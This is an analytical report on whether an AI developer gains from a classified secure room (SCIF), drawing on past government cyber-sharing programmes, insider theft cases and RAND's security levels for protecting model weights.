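Those three engineers learn from a classified finding that a foreign group often breaks in through a particular remote-support program. The agency lets them tell their colleagues only to treat any new use of the program as urgent. The night analysts comply. After 40 harmless alerts in a row, they would normally relax the rule, and with most rules they would be right to do so. They can't tell that this rule is different because the engineers can't explain the reason for it.

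An instruction of this kind will last longer if it has a named owner, a review date and a precise action, such as disconnecting the machine and calling the owner. The owner can also ask the agency to approve a true but general reason, for example that the program has unusually wide access. Making up a reason would be a mistake, because colleagues who discover the lie will trust the next instruction less.

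A missing explanation can itself reveal where a rule came from. If every ordinary rule has a paragraph of background and five have none, the whole team will know which five came from the SCIF. The engineers should ask the agency whether that matters before they write the first rule without an explanation.

A fairly junior cleared engineer may need to ask the uncleared head of the team to shut down a system that customers are paying for. The company should decide in advance who has the authority to order a shutdown without giving reasons, and have a cleared executive review each case afterwards.

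### Nights, holidays and resignations

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one cleared person on shift at all times would take about five people, allowing for holidays and illness. The team has three, and the limit on how many people a contractor may clear could prevent it from adding more, so it will have to rely on on-call staff.

If the remote-support alert goes off at three in the morning, the analyst on duty can phone a cleared engineer but can't discuss the finding on an ordinary line. The engineer has to drive to the office, open the SCIF, read the report and come out with an instruction. That could easily take an hour, and intruders can do a lot of damage in that time. A list of actions approved in advance would let the analyst disconnect the affected machines before phoning the engineer.

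Cover is unreliable when only a few people are cleared. Suppose that each cleared person is out of reach a fifth of the time. With only one such person, nobody could read the finding on 73 days a year. With two, both would be out of reach on about 15 days, and with three, all would be out of reach on about three. The real figures for two or three people would be worse because people tend to take the same holidays, and an attacker could time an attack for those days.

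Resignations are harder to cover. An engineer may give two weeks' notice, but clearing a successor takes about eight months, and the engineer can't explain the rules to anyone who hasn't yet been read in.

A classified register would reduce the damage by listing every unexplained rule, the finding behind it and the conditions for removing it. The register would stay in the SCIF's safe, under the same retention limits as other classified papers. The developer could also ask its sponsor to start clearing a replacement as soon as one of the three says they may leave.

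### Working without the usual AI tools

Security staff at an AI developer probably use AI models to sort alerts, search logs and write detection rules. Inside the SCIF, each tool would need separate approval, so engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic might not be able to use even their own company's model.

Working without an AI agent inside the facility hardly matters for one short report. It matters more when engineers need to compare a classified attack method with six months of logs, because they would have to do by hand much of what the agent does for them outside the facility. A model that runs entirely on one machine might be easier to approve than a cloud service, but the company would have to buy suitable hardware and carry in every update on a disc.

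### What happened at telecom firms, utilities and banks

Companies outside the defence industry have received classified cyber warnings for more than a decade. Most of the programmes that auditors examined supplied indicators, such as hostile internet addresses or fingerprints of malicious code, rather than findings about a particular company's weaknesses. These programmes are still the best evidence of how classified warnings fit into ordinary security work.

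The largest of them was modelled on a 2011 Pentagon pilot in which defence contractors or their internet providers used secret NSA data to block attacks. About 20 companies were taking part halfway through the 90-day trial, when deputy defence secretary William Lynn announced that it had supplied hundreds of new fingerprints and stopped hundreds of attempted intrusions, according to Miles in *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*.

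Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who studied the pilot for the Pentagon, were less enthusiastic. According to the Benton Institute's *Cyber defense effort is mixed, study finds*, they judged the early fingerprints "stale when deployed". In many cases the data stopped only what the companies could have stopped themselves. This doesn't contradict Lynn, who counted blocked attacks but not how many would have succeeded without the data. The researchers did find that internet carriers could be trusted with the NSA's data, and that companies with weaker defences could benefit most. A leading AI developer probably has stronger defences than those companies.

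In February 2013 President Obama ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to open the scheme to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, under the name Enhanced Cybersecurity Services. A company could buy protection from an approved provider that handled the classified data, or qualify to receive the data itself for use only on its own network. The second option is the closest precedent for a developer with its own SCIF.

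The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) counted only 40 participating companies, all from the defence, energy and communications sectors. Another 22 had signed agreements to become providers or receive the data directly, but most lacked the necessary security. DHS had two working providers and had enrolled no other company in either role since taking over the programme. Vetting could take eight months, and the government paid none of the costs. Federal News Network's *DHS finds classified cyber sharing program slow to take off* reported that about 54 companies were interested but few had decided to invest.

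The companies that did take part may have received little that was secret. DHS sent 50 to 60 indicators three times a week, and one of the only two providers told the auditors that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere.

DHS shut the programme down in December 2023, along with a related system that protected federal networks. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) explains that DHS's cybersecurity agency had concluded that classified indicators cost more in technology and staff than their successes justified. A developer shouldn't build a SCIF to receive lists like these. A warning that identifies a stolen password on the developer's own network could be far more valuable, but the auditors didn't measure such warnings separately.

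Banks and utilities mostly receive unclassified versions of intelligence. The Treasury rewrites intelligence for financial companies after its intelligence office has checked the text, and it authorised no clearances for this purpose in 2023 or 2024. The Department of Energy runs a programme that collects signs of attack from devices at the edge of companies' networks and reports back to the industry. It shared no classified indicators in those two years, although it had a procedure for doing so.

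An AI developer could propose a similar arrangement, in which cleared government analysts compare its network data with classified information and send back instructions. The developer would have to decide how much of its customers' traffic to let the analysts see. The borrowed room has a precedent in public transport, where the Transportation Security Administration gives joint classified briefings to the security directors of transit systems, according to JD Supra, a legal news site.

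Clearances for these purposes are fairly rare. DHS authorised 256 for private-sector partners in 2023 and 396 in 2024, an average of about 25 for each critical sector in the second year. The FBI authorised 12 in 2023 and 19 in 2024, seven of which were still under investigation when the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General reported. The FBI can also grant short-term access after an abbreviated background check, which could be the most useful option for a developer with a break-in under way and nobody cleared. The inspectors didn't count how often the FBI had used this option.

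Complaints about the usefulness of government cyber threat warnings date back to at least 2010. In a GAO survey covered that year by Route Fifty's *Government, industry fall short in sharing cyber threat data*, only 27% of 56 industry representatives felt the government gave them timely and actionable warnings to a great or moderate extent. Gregory Wilshusen, who co-wrote a later GAO report, told American Banker that getting clearances to the right people was an "ongoing issue".

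GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023) drew on interviews with 14 federal agencies and seven other organisations. Thirteen of the 21 named limited sharing of classified or sensitive information as a problem, ten named slowness, and nine named information they couldn't act on. The two surveys used different questions and respondents, so they don't show whether these problems got better or worse.

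Unclassified warnings can also be hard to use. DHS received about one million indicators and defensive measures through its unclassified system in 2023 and more than ten million in 2024. The Commerce Department objected that many lacked the context to show whether they still mattered, and energy companies were growing tired of the volume. Declassified warnings that the Treasury received from other agencies often came with no explanation. An uncleared analyst who gets such a warning is in much the same position as one whose cleared colleague can't explain an instruction.

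GAO recommended in 2023 that the White House's cyber office measure the results of information sharing, but the office disagreed. A developer could measure its own results with little effort. For each finding, the cleared engineers would note in the SCIF whether it led to a repair the team wouldn't otherwise have made, and how long the repair took. After a year or two of using borrowed SCIFs, those notes would be better evidence for or against building one than anything the government has published.

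## Whether a secure room makes model weights safer

If the NSA accredited the San Francisco developer's SCIF, the company's model weights would be as easy to steal as before. The room protects the government's reports, but the weights are in data centres that may be in other states, and a thief can reach them over a network without going near the room.

Some copies of the weights may be outside data centres. *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI laboratories sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but that this would probably become rarer.

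A SCIF for briefings can make model weights safer only indirectly. Engineers might learn something there that leads them to fix a security flaw, or the careful habits people follow in the room might spread to the rest of the company.

### Whether classified warnings stop break-ins

The closest thing to a public test is the Pentagon's 2011 pilot with NSA data. According to ExecutiveGov, which summarised a Washington Post report, the participating companies detected 52 cases of malicious activity, only two of them through NSA data they didn't already have.

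Two cases out of 52 could still be valuable, since catching one break-in in time might prevent the theft of a developer's weights. But the pilot tested automatic filters, so it is poor evidence about a room where engineers read reports.

The telecom industry's experience with Salt Typhoon, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, is also discouraging. Starks reports in *‘Whatever we did was not enough’* that some of the largest telecom companies first heard of the group from a Wall Street Journal article in September 2024. The group breached AT&T and Verizon even though both had taken part in the Pentagon pilot and had had access to classified channels for years.

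A former US official told CyberScoop that CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, had warned about the vulnerabilities the group would exploit. The official thought the warnings were too vague and not aimed at telecoms. More specific warnings might have helped, but the government may not have had any to give. In 2025, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem told a House committee that CISA had not known how the break-in happened or how to stop another.

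In at least one case, a company discovered an intrusion itself. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that investigators at an unnamed American telecom company had found malware used by Chinese state hackers, which had been on its systems for seven months starting in the summer of 2023. Western intelligence agencies received an unclassified report about it.

The government can also give urgent classified briefings to companies that have no SCIF. After Russian hackers knocked out much of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite network in 2022, US intelligence officials briefed executives from other satellite operators. Those without clearances received temporary ones, according to Via Satellite (2022). Erin Miller, who directs the space industry's information-sharing centre, called the briefing a milestone. Nobody seems to have reported that a company stopped an attack because of the briefing.

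There appears to be no public example of a company stopping a break-in because of something its staff read in their own SCIF. Such cases may exist, since an agency would have good reason to keep them secret to protect a source. A developer deciding whether to build a SCIF therefore has to take most of the benefit on trust.

### Whether the habits spread

People who work in a SCIF get into the habit of leaving their phones outside, checking who is behind them at the door and locking up before they go home. Some of those habits would help protect model weights if the rest of the company adopted them.

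Experience at defence contractors suggests that a secure room may not make model weights safer. In early 2018, Chinese government hackers stole 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor, including plans for a submarine-launched anti-ship missile, the Washington Post reported that June. The contractor had kept this material on its unclassified network. The Post didn't name the contractor, so it is unclear whether it had a SCIF, but a company doing sensitive weapons work presumably knew more about security than most.

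A developer could introduce such habits without a SCIF, for example by banning personal devices from the rooms where staff work on weights or requiring two people to approve each copy.

### Whether cleared staff become targets

A SCIF also makes its users easier to identify. If the same eight engineers leave their phones in lockers by its door every week, a visitor or a cleaner could soon work out who uses the room, and so could an intruder who reads the company's calendars. Applying for a clearance creates another record that could be stolen. In 2015 the government disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management.

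It's hard to judge how much danger this adds. Engineers who can reach a leading model's weights are already attractive targets, and no public case seems to show a foreign intelligence service targeting an AI company's employee because of a SCIF. The developer can make its cleared staff less conspicuous by keeping the room out of shared calendars and asking them not to mention their clearances on online profiles.

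A bigger concern is that one engineer may know both how to reach the weights and what US intelligence knows about the people trying to steal them. A foreign service that recruited this engineer would get both. The developer could seek clearances only for people with no access to the weights, but that would exclude some of the engineers best able to use the intelligence.

### When the thief has a clearance

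In 1974, Christopher Boyce joined TRW, a contractor in Redondo Beach, California, that built satellites to eavesdrop on Soviet missile tests. He was soon working in the company's "Black Vault", a secure communications room that handled CIA messages. He copied documents there, and his childhood friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold them to Soviet officers in Mexico City. The scheme ended in January 1977, when Mexican police arrested Lee outside the Soviet embassy with microfilm.

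Boyce worked inside the vault, so its locks didn't stop him. He later told a Senate subcommittee that investigators had not interviewed any of his friends before clearing him, and he described colleagues drinking at work. Today's continuous checks and insider threat programmes might have caught some of these problems, but they haven't ended thefts by insiders.

In October 2025 Peter Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets from Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Williams had been its general manager. Over three years he used a portable drive to take at least eight components from its secure network, and sold them to a Russian broker. For a time he also led the company's investigation into a leak.

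In January 2026, a federal grand jury indicted a systems administrator at a Maryland contractor for unlawfully passing on and keeping national defence information. The FBI alleged that the administrator took notes on classified material in a SCIF, and that agents found a document marked Secret in a lunchbox in the administrator's car.

Model weights would be harder to carry out than a few pages of notes. They run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank report based partly on interviews with security experts. But their size helps only if the company controls what leaves. When the FBI searched the home of NSA contractor Harold Martin in 2016, it seized digital storage holding an estimated 50 terabytes of data, at least some of it classified.

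### RAND's five levels and what followed

A much larger proposal is to put the computers that hold the weights inside a building like a SCIF. Much of the discussion builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defines five security levels by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
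|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, in guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Restricted software for using the weights, and an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and some TEMPEST protection |
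| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, and protection equivalent to that for Top Secret and SCI |

A laboratory that kept weights on laptops would not reach SL2. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that Google claimed in its Gemini 2.5 documentation to have aligned its security with that level.

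RAND's researchers concluded in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. For the top two levels, some of the experts they consulted insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded a year earlier, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of requirements for the top level. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though not all contributors necessarily endorse it.

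The draft uses construction rules from Directive 705, but the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the building, and company vetting would replace government clearances. A developer could therefore spend heavily on a building with a SCIF's walls and alarms and still not be allowed to read SCI there unless an agency separately accredited a room.

NIST, the federal standards institute, has started work in the same area. In July 2026 it held a workshop with sessions on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres (NIST 2026). The same month, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft comparison of AI data centres with older supercomputing sites. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, outside classified settings ordinary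 standards rarely call for enough protection against stray signals.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo warns that AI models will increasingly help hackers with few resources. A developer that aims only to stop today's criminals may therefore need to keep strengthening its defences.

Some of a SCIF's features protect ideas better than they protect weights. Soundproof walls can stop an outsider from overhearing a new training method, but they won't stop anyone from copying a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal algorithmic knowledge and notes that a brief conversation or a visible screen can reveal a training method. A developer worried about eavesdropping could soundproof its own meeting rooms without asking an agency to accredit them.

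### SCIF-accredited data centres for the government

On 30 July 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) and the defence contractor Leidos said they would work together on AI services for the military and intelligence agencies. CoreWeave "plans to offer" its computing platform in SCIF-accredited data centres, where agencies could train, adjust and run models. Leidos would help with accreditation and connect the service to the agencies' work.

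The headline of the news report *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) is more confident than the announcement supports. The companies named no site or opening date, and what they deploy will depend on agencies' needs and federal funding priorities. But the basic idea is well tested. Amazon introduced an isolated commercial cloud for Top Secret work in 2014.

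The White House wants more secure computing for the government as well. In section 4(b) of the June memorandum, it ordered officials to prepare a roadmap within 90 days (by 3 September) for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a test range, subject to funding. The section doesn't mention SCIFs. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) describes the facilities as places to "run future AI systems at scale".

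These plans would protect the copy of a model that the government uses, but the developer would still have other copies, including those it uses to serve customers. RAND's researchers warned in 2024 that thieves can get the weights from a less secure copy, however well the company protects the rest. Supplying a model to a SCIF-accredited data centre therefore does not protect the copies on the developer's own network, and it creates one more copy to protect.

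### Why a finished model is easier to isolate

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for buildings that only run trained models. They would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. According to the report, developers could build them now with proven technology. It recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, because limited connections and fixed software make them unsuitable for many other uses. An agency can work within those limits by installing a finished model, letting a limited number of cleared analysts use it and rarely changing the software.

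Weights are harder to protect when a building serves the public, because its limit on outgoing data must be higher. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and each user receives 200 bytes of text a second, or about 35 words. A building serving 500 analysts at once could cap its outgoing data at 100 kilobytes a second. A thief who took over the whole connection would need more than seven months to copy the weights. To serve a million people at once, the building would need 200 megabytes a second, and the same theft would take less than three hours.

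The developer could spread those million users across 100 buildings, so that stealing the weights from any one of them took more than 11 days, but it would then have 100 copies to guard. Serving the public also exposes a model to distillation through its answers, which physical barriers can't prevent. Nevo told AI Frontiers in 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights.

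Training is difficult for different reasons. Researchers change the code constantly and bring in large amounts of outside data, and a big training run may use several sites. Under the SL5 draft, engineers could not write and run code interactively where the weights are, and would have to test and sign every program before running it there. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times, and anyone without the highest level of company vetting would need an escort.

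Each group of computers with direct access to the weights would have to stay in one building. Staff would carry large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make training across several sites infeasible. They mention that sites might exchange updates by drive once a day, but call this speculative. A developer under these rules could easily fall behind a competitor that accepted more risk.

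The Task Force partly answers this objection. Its main example is a laboratory close to automating AI research, whose best models are worth more doing research inside the company than serving customers. Such a laboratory could keep its most valuable model off the internet and sell access to weaker ones. The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, which means planning the buildings and hardware years before anyone knows whether they will be needed.

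Vetting the staff may be harder than constructing the building. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can screen people well enough to stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and suggest that developers may need government help, possibly through classified contracts. A developer that used such contracts to protect its weights would need a sponsor and a facility clearance, even if it never wanted a classified briefing.
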